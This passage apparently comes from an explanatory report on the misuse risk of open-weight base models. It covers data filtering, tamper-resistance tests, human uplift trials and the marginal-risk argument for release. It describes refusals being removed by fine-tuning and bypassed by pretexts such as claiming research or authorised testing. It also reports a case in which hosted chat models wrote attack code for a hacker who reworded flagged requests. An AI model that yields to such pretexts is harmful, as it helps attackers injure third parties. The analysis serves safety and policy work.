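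A tester can accidentally make a weak safeguard look strong. If the attack uses an unsuitable setting, the training fails for a reason unrelated to the safeguard. A real attacker would change the setting and try again.

Stopping a test too early has the same effect. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the earlier case studies from two defences to six, and tracks the model's harmfulness and general ability as the attacker continues training. If a safeguard held for 500 steps and collapsed by step 600, for example, a test that ended at 500 steps would count it as a success, even though the attacker needed at most 100 more. Plotting the whole curve shows how much training it takes to break the safeguard and whether the model is still useful afterwards.

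Developers may also test against the wrong kind of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that need no fine-tuning to attack models defended against fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three sets of harmful requests. These defences are designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something, but a pretrained model already contains a lot of harmful knowledge. Shared collections of attacks, such as *TamperBench* (2026), should make narrow tests less common, though the best attack score over a larger collection is still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

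### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training and unlearning normally come after pretraining, so they do little to make a released base model safer. The main safeguard for a base model is a lack of dangerous knowledge, which its developer can try to achieve by removing the relevant documents from the training data before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Software first checked every document against a list of terms taken from biology papers related to biological threats. About 92% passed. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers replaced the rest with other text. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens and restored those that seemed harmless. Filtering used less than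 1% as much compute as training.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used public multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

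The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no separate instruction training, so the paper comes much closer than the gpt-oss study to a worst-case test of base checkpoints. It is a small test, though, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original biology questions. They also say their models are weaker than other open models of similar size.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores. These results are consistent with later safeguards hiding knowledge and filtering preventing models from acquiring it.

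Teaching the models false information was less successful. The researchers added documents containing deliberate errors to the last part of pretraining, expecting this to make the knowledge harder to recover. The added documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better.

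### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the matching abstract. An attacker who already has the right document therefore doesn't need to retrain the model.

Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt, even those with both filtering and circuit breaking.

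How much this helps an attacker is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool can read the documents without a model. A model might still help a novice by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. But human experts search their own subject better than other people do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model could be worse at finding the right paper, even if it can read it well. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

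Demonstrations also weaken the filter somewhat. With 16 worked questions and answers in the prompt, the filtered models resisted better than the unfiltered model but not as well as models with circuit breaking. Some of the gain may come from learning the test format, since the demonstrations didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

### Why OpenAI's filtering had no clear effect

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the cut mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests and twice as much biology-related data. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

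This result doesn't really contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because removing half of the material on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. If 20 documents explain the same fact, removing half leaves ten, which may be enough for a large model to learn it, while a filter that catches 95% leaves only one. The two models compared were also developed separately, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect.

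Wallace and colleagues suggest that if twice as much biology data makes little difference, attackers may not gain much by adding biology data to gpt-oss. But the same result could mean that gpt-oss had already learned most of what the missing data would have added, in which case reducing the biology data gave no protection.

Filtering probably also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with a harmful request. That would explain why the base model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text did worst in their completion test. Casper and colleagues report mixed results even for knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example,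 need more extensive filtering.

### What it would cost to relearn the missing knowledge

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which costs about $136 at $4 per processor-hour. The filtered models still resisted after that much training, so $136 is not the price of restoring the knowledge. Nor is it a guaranteed minimum, since better data or a better method might restore more for less money.

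O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing power. The 24,453 documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including writing the test questions. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find considerable expertise to build a good training set, but nobody knows how good it would have to be.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the effect of filtering by the compute a developer uses in training, not the compute an attacker would need. It compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts text on the restricted subject equally well. If the filtered model took C_f operations to train and the unfiltered one took C_b, the filter slowed learning by a factor of C_f/C_b.

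The study finds that this slowdown grows as models get bigger. Suppose an unfiltered model's prediction error is aC^(−α) after C operations and a filtered model's is bC^(−β), with β smaller than α because filtered models improve more slowly on the restricted subject. Setting the two errors equal gives

C_f/C_b = (b/a)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − β/α).

If β were 80% of α, for instance, every tenfold increase in training compute would multiply the slowdown by about 1.6. An attacker's costs can't be inferred from this, because the attacker starts with a finished model that can already handle language and general science and only has to add one subject.

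A rough upper estimate of the attacker's cost comes from assuming that they train the finished model once on as much text as the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the last part, or about 47 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on that many tokens would take about 1,350 processor-hours and cost about $5,400. The researchers' own fine-tuning ran about four times slower than this rule predicts, so $21,000 may be more realistic.

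The estimated cost rises steeply with model size. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, putting back the same share of removed text would cost about $1.5 million even at the faster speed, which is within the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker but beyond that of most others. The actual cost could be far lower, because a keyword filter also removes much harmless biology that an attacker would not need to put back. An attacker who could identify the few documents that matter would save most of the money, but identifying them takes the kind of expertise the filter was supposed to keep out of the model.

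## Trials with people and reports of real misuse

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker for gpt-oss had a seven-figure computing budget and the skill to run large-scale reinforcement learning. Most people who might misuse a model have neither. Trials with volunteers show what help such people get from a model, and records of actual misuse show which models they choose.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini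 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations. Nobody taught the participants any techniques beyond laboratory safety or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have had any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

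The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, even a one-sided test would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as this trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

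Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that someone with a chat model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect on a single task unlikely, but the result is consistent with both a doubling and no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

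The models seem to have helped people more with starting than with finishing. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others did but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

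Many participants also got less help from the models than they could have. Everyone had four hours of training in using chat models, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Using a base checkpoint would have taken more skill, so a novice would probably get less help from one than from a chat model with similar knowledge, unless someone else had prepared the prompts.

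Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The models are also more than a year old, and people have had more practice with chat models since then.

### Novices at a computer

Models help novices more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several chat models did better than those with only internet access on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

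The paper's abstract describes the participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The paper reports a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models answered about three and a half times as many questions correctly. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

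That is still a much bigger effect than in the laboratory trial. A model that produces text is well suited to written questions, and nobody has to carry out the answers by hand. The result is therefore a better guide to harms done on a computer, such as fraud or hacking, than to harms that need a laboratory.

However, the novices often did worse than the models would have done alone. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, novices with models 25%, and experts without models about 33%. The novices may have asked poor questions, or rejected good answers because they didn't recognize them as good. Both problems would probably be worse with a base model.

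The exception among the eight sets was a virology design problem for which every participant received the key paper. Participants with models scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. The researchers suspect that models help less once someone has the right document, but they had also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions.

The trial is now cited as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder novices. Its abstract reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining risky information despite safeguards. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave "no indication" of difficulty in overcoming them, which would include people who never mentioned safeguards. Participants were also answering test questions and weren't stating any intent to cause harm, so their prompts may have been unlikely to trigger refusals.

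A larger trial found a more uneven effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested a model before release with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned with the internet alone, some had the model from the start, and others planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

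The researchers called uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for writing a new plan and for revising one. The model met this standard only in the radiological domain. The standard is strict, so a model could miss it and still have an effect. In the chemical domain, for example, the model improved the practical side of plans people had already written, but not the science.

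Experts also rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, yet there was no material uplift in either domain. Experts can therefore rate an answer highly even when it doesn't give a novice a much better plan. This is another reason to be careful with the scores GPT-4 gave in Wang and colleagues' study.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon added safety training and updated its content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Someone who had the weights could get around both measures.

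### Trials with open weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran an early test of what removing refusals does for a user. Seventeen people spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a virus that caused a past pandemic. They used two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one that still refused and one trained not to refuse. The researchers call the first version "Base", but it was the chat model, so the trial did not test a base checkpoint.

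The unaltered chat model refused nearly all openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful, but none gathered everything they needed, though one came very close. The altered model often invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of participants' time. The researchers, who knew the subject, found that it could guide a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

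The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether the model helps more than a search engine. It does suggest that once a model stops refusing, novices still struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that this is what limits them.

Reflection, an American company, used a similar trial to support releasing the weights of its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Ten novices used each model for five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans.

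Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The average was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons.

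Ten people per group is too few to rule out occasional successes. If a model enabled one novice in ten to produce a useful plan, a group of ten would contain no such person 35% of the time (0.9^10). The one high score matters because the danger of a rare success may outweigh the reassurance of a poor average. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it compares Beam with another model but doesn't measure how much either helps beyond a search engine.

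Refusals may have affected the comparison too. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If the version of Beam in the trial refused about as often, some participants using it may have scored zero because the model refused to help. A trial of a helpful-only version would have avoided this problem.

### No trial of a base checkpoint

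| Trial | People | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 | Llama 2 chat model without refusals | The same chat model with refusals |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Hosted chat models | Internet only |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 | Hosted chat models | Internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Amazon's model before release | Internet only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Beam before release | Kimi K3 |

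None of these trials appears to have given people a base checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues list 11 studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026, including their own, and don't identify any as using a base model, although some entries omit the model or describe it only as anonymised. This is the largest gap in the evidence on how much effort it takes to misuse base checkpoints. The claim that novices would find them too awkward and the claim that almost anyone could exploit them both rest on experiments in which researchers did the prompting.

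A trial could fill the gap by giving similar novices the same harmless stand-in tasks with one of four sets of tools: the internet alone, a base checkpoint, the same checkpoint with demonstrations written by an expert, or a chat model from the same family with its refusals removed. Comparing the two base checkpoint groups would show how much a shared expert prompt reduces the difficulty. Comparing the group given demonstrations with the chat model group would show whether an attacker has any reason to use the base checkpoint.

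### What one plain question gets

Other tests imitate a low-effort user without recruiting people. In July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists published a pilot benchmark that tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with requests for help with terrorism. They asked each question once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then gave the content. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases, as Messenger's did, could have counted all 72% as refusals. The graders judged that about a third of all responses gave more help with weapons or attacks than an ordinary search would.

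The easiest way around the refusals was to give a more acceptable reason for asking. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, though the technical content was the same. Claiming to be a researcher takes no skill, compute or money. Refusals also depended on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about subjects such as avoiding detection.

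Other people had already removed the refusals from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anyone could download both from mainstream repositories, so a user who could run one would not need to give it an excuse for a harmful request.

The specialists call their figures lower bounds because a real user can rephrase a question or try again. If attempts were independent, three attempts at a 42% compliance rate would get at least one answer about 80% of the time (1 − 0.58³). The real gain is probably smaller, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. Only the compliance figures are clearly lower bounds. The share of responses rated useful could be too high or too low, because it depends on the graders' judgement.

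The specialists also note that removing refusals gets harder as models grow and can damage performance, but that researchers have done it on a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer. The specialists regard its size as a logistical problem rather than a safeguard, because somebody with enough hardware could run an altered copy and sell access to it. Customers would need no more skill than users of any other chatbot.

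### What misusers have used

In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes an unusually detailed report by OALABS Research on a recent case in which an unskilled hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were both hosted chat models with safeguards, but the safeguards barely slowed the attacker down. He claimed to be carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted. With a base checkpoint, he would have avoided only those ten rewordings, and he would have had to do without the tool use and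 long sequences of actions that made the attacks possible.

Uren argues that the same hacker could now get similar automation from Qwen 3.6, a model people can run on their own computers. This prediction may be right, but in the recorded case he chose the hosted models. The prediction is also about models trained to follow instructions and use tools, so it isn't evidence that base checkpoints would work as well.

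Evidence on terrorism is much less detailed. By July 2026, the specialists behind the pilot had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The specialists' published summary doesn't break the cases down by type of model, so it doesn't show whether anyone used open weights, let alone a base checkpoint.

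Chat models without refusals are easy to find. Casper and colleagues count thousands, and Gopal and colleagues note that altered versions of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared within two days of its release. But availability doesn't show how often criminals use them. Download counts wouldn't show that either, because researchers and hobbyists download these models too, and any number of people can share one downloaded copy.

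### Why private misuse goes unseen

OALABS learned how the hacker worked because it received a copy of his files from a computer he had broken into and was using for attacks. He had carelessly edited his own résumé there, with his full name on it. Investigators are more likely to catch careless people, so known cases probably make misusers look less skilled than they are.

Known cases also over-represent misuse of hosted models. A company can search its records for suspicious conversations and publish what it finds, but it has no records of what people do with a model on their own machines. Hacking victims may call in investigators, but their records usually show the break-in, not which model wrote the code. Someone who only asks a model on their own computer for advice may leave no trace anywhere else.

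Suppose 100 people misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse models on their own machines. If 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the private ones became known (these figures are invented), the public would hear of 20 hosted cases and one private case, even though both kinds are equally common.

A lack of reported private cases would be only weak evidence that few people misuse the models privately. If each private misuser had a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of hearing of none would be about 37% with 100 misusers (0.99^100) and about 90% with ten. The absence of reports would therefore favour ten misusers over 100 by about 2.5 to 1. The real detection rates are unknown, and the lower the rate for private misuse, the weaker this evidence becomes.

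Reports also lag behind misuse, because arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the act. If companies make their hosted models harder to misuse, some users may switch to models they can run privately. Reported cases could then fall even if just as many people were misusing models.

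## The marginal-risk argument for releasing base checkpoints

Because little private misuse comes to light, developers can't easily judge a new release by the harm that earlier ones did. They can instead compare it with what is already available elsewhere. By that standard, a base checkpoint could be easy to misuse and still be reasonable to publish if people can get equally good help from other models.

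### Where the argument comes from

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the use of marginal risk in this debate to a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. The brief urged people to compare open models with closed models or with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a method with six steps:

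- identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the defences that exist without open models;
- give evidence of the risk that open models add;
- assess how easily society could defend against the added risk;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six was Gopal and colleagues' trial with Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information about dangerous viruses is also on the internet, so a model's ability to supply it doesn't show that the model adds risk.

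Marginal-risk analysis doesn't always favour release. In preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because fine-tuned open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce them. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, so it is a poor guide to current models.

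The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in a 2024 report on open weights. The *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from comparable closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open weights already in circulation. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at that time.

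NTIA warned that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also said that tests of published models reveal little about future ones, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do.

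OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses marginal risk more narrowly, to decide when OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

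A base checkpoint would have trouble meeting the last of those conditions, because filtered training data is almost the only safeguard it can have.

### The premises

Applied to base checkpoints, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Getting a certain kind of harmful help from the base checkpoint takes a certain amount of effort.
2. People can already get help that is at least as good elsewhere, for no more effort.
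3. A release that makes harmful help neither better nor easier to get adds little risk.

It follows that releasing the checkpoint adds little risk.

Let E_b be the effort needed with the base checkpoint and E_0 the least effort needed to get equally good help elsewhere. After the release, an attacker can choose whichever takes less, so the release saves that attacker

max(0, E_0 − E_b).

If someone can already get the harmful help in ten hours, releasing a base checkpoint saves them six hours if getting the help from it takes four, and no time if it takes 15.

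How hard a base model is to use therefore doesn't determine by itself how much risk its release adds. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that E_b is lower than people assumed. But even if almost anyone could exploit the Llama 2 base models, releasing them would add little risk if E_0 was just as low. And a base checkpoint that was very hard to use could still add a lot of risk if it contained dangerous knowledge that no other available model did.

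The first premise is hard to dispute but also hard to quantify, because researchers haven't measured how many hours people of different skill levels need to get harmful help from a base checkpoint. Without that figure, a developer who claims that the base checkpoint takes more effort than the alternatives is estimating one side of the comparison.

The second premise depends on which alternatives count. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a hosted version of the same model. With a hosted model, the owner can raise E_0 by fixing weaknesses and closing accounts, while E_b can only fall. The premise is more likely to hold when the alternatives are other downloadable models, because nobody can withdraw those.

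Whether the premise holds also depends on the attacker. A stripped chat model is easier for a novice, who can use it like any other chatbot. A team that wants to train a model on its own material might find the base checkpoint more useful. If so, the premise is true for the novice but false for the team.

The third premise is plausible for a single release, but it covers only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework gives no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

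### What people can already download

The alternatives are much better than they were when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

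On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not a leading model even when it was new. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but the results suggest that open models lag further behind on work with many steps.

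Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers only had to repeat the attempt a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The non-profit SaferAI found even less resistance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 might still refuse some of a criminal's requests, since benchmark tasks may look more legitimate. But an attacker making requests like SaferAI's would have no safeguard to get past.

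This strongly supports the second premise in cybersecurity. An attacker who can download a capable model that already follows instructions, uses tools and rarely refuses has little reason to struggle with a base checkpoint of similar or lower ability. AISI warns against extending its result to other subjects. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on a general capability index, but that index doesn't measure help with biological weapons.

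The gap is also a way to express marginal risk in time. AISI treats it as a period in which defenders can prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If existing open models are five months behind and a new open release is only one month behind, the release shortens that period by about four months. A release that only matches existing open models does not shorten it.

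### A base checkpoint beside its chat version

If a developer releases a base model and its chat version on the same day, the base checkpoint saves an attacker at most the effort of removing the chat model's refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023, that took less than $200 of computing plus some skilled labour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one altered copy can spread to a large number of users. Once that happens, the base checkpoint saves most attackers no effort.

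This reasoning holds only while the chat model's safeguards are weak. If a developer found a way to make refusals or unlearning survive fine-tuning, E_0 would rise sharply, but a base checkpoint from before that training would have none of the protection, and attackers would use it instead. Releasing the base checkpoint therefore adds more risk as the chat model's safeguards improve.

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model launched in October 2026, extra safety training because people can modify open weights. A base checkpoint of the same model would lack any of that training done after pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this weakness because the base and chat versions both lack whatever the developer removed.

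A developer can also misuse the comparison by treating half of its own release as the baseline. Suppose that publishing either the base checkpoint or the chat model alone would enable 10 attackers, and publishing both would enable 11. Each then adds only one attacker if the other is already public, but publishing the pair adds 11. Under NTIA's conditions, the baseline consists of weights already in circulation, so a developer can't use one half of a new release to justify the other.

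### A base checkpoint on its own

NTIA notes that a developer may publish a base model but keep the product built from it closed. The developer has then released no chat version whose safety training could be removed, so the alternatives to the base model are other developers' models.

As released, such a checkpoint would probably be worse than those alternatives for any project with many steps, because it would lack their post-training. Even GLM-5.2, which has had post-training, got only about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step attack. The comparison is less certain for single questions, because a base checkpoint trained on unusual or better data could contain information that the available chat models lack.

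But after a developer releases a base checkpoint, other companies and hobbyists usually train it to follow instructions, mostly for harmless reasons, and may not teach it to refuse anything. Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the interaction between groups matters more than any one group, because skilled people can publish a modified model that unskilled people then run. Their example is a chat model stripped of its safeguards, but the same could happen with a base checkpoint that somebody has turned into an assistant.

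The fairest comparison for this pretrained model is probably with other downloadable pretrained models, since any of them could go through the same later training. Pretraining is the stage attackers are least able to afford. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series took 3.3 million processor-hours, or about $6 million at February 2024 prices. That is 50,000 times the upper estimate of $120 for light instruction training. Releasing a base checkpoint would therefore give attackers something they couldn't have bought only if it were stronger than any already in circulation.

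### A chat model without its base

OpenAI published gpt-oss only as post-trained models. Withholding the base checkpoints protects people only to the extent that the post-trained models' safeguards hold. If someone can remove the models' refusals for a few hundred dollars, withholding the base checkpoints prevents hardly any misuse and deprives researchers of them.

A developer in this position may already have evidence about the base checkpoint. Under its framework, OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, and it also considers fine-tuning if it intends to release the weights. If this altered chat model stays well below a danger threshold, the base checkpoint probably would too, since it starts with less skill. That inference fails if post-training removed dangerous knowledge that the base checkpoint still has. The developer could check for this directly by giving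 the base checkpoint light instruction training and running the same tests, which would take little work compared with the rest of the evaluation.

### Which version is better for harmful training

A base checkpoint might add risk even if its chat version is also released, because it might respond better to harmful training. It has fewer refusals to undo, and its answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues' maths tests suggest that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model produces. Chat training may also be of little use to an attacker who wants a model to imitate a particular kind of writing, as McGuffie and Newhouse's centre trained GPT-2 to do.

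For technical projects, the chat model is probably a better starting point than the base model, because its developer has already trained it in reasoning and tool use and its refusals are easy to remove.

The evidence for both views is indirect, because neither Wang and colleagues nor OpenAI gave a base model harmful training. A proper test would be to train the base and chat versions of one model on the same material with the same budget and compare the help they give. Without that test, it would be rash to assume that the chat version is more dangerous in every domain.

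### Who publishes base checkpoints, and why

Meta published Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, and developers have since released base checkpoints of newer models, including the Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested. Some developers give reasons that have more to do with research and adaptation than with risk.

OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released a base model called Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes checkpoints from earlier in training, logs, code and the data for the main training phase. Researchers can pick a checkpoint and see what the training run was doing at that point. Two days earlier, Ai2, an American research institute, began a week of releases that it says make all the components behind its AI available to researchers. Such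 openness is unusual. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Prelude has about nine billion parameters, and NTIA's report cites models with fewer than ten billion as an example of what it doesn't cover. Size is a crude measure of danger, but a model this small seems unlikely to give attackers much that GLM-5.2 doesn't.

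Base checkpoints lack safety filters, which worries safety specialists but makes the checkpoints useful to researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers' safety measures can complicate some research or make it impossible. They cite a project that needed models without safety filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Published weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models.

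Researchers also need base checkpoints to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, and much of the evidence about how dangerous these checkpoints are comes from people who had access to them. Lin and colleagues could compare Llama 2's base and chat versions token by token only because Meta had published both. Kissane and colleagues ran base models and found that they refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to test data filtering because they needed full control of the pretraining data.

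Some of this research could continue without public release. When a model is too risky to publish outright, Tse and colleagues recommend staged release, access for vetted researchers, or controlled downloads, which they say keep many of the benefits of openness. Z.ai, which helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and Z.ai published the weights last. Four or five months earlier, it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

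Vetting also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and independent researchers without well-known employers may be left out. Vetting suits a base checkpoint near the limits of current ability much better than one like Prelude, where the restrictions would hinder researchers more than they would hinder attackers.

### When small additions accumulate

Each release changes the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even if every release looks acceptable on its own. If each of 20 releases raised the total risk by 5%, the final risk would be about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20).

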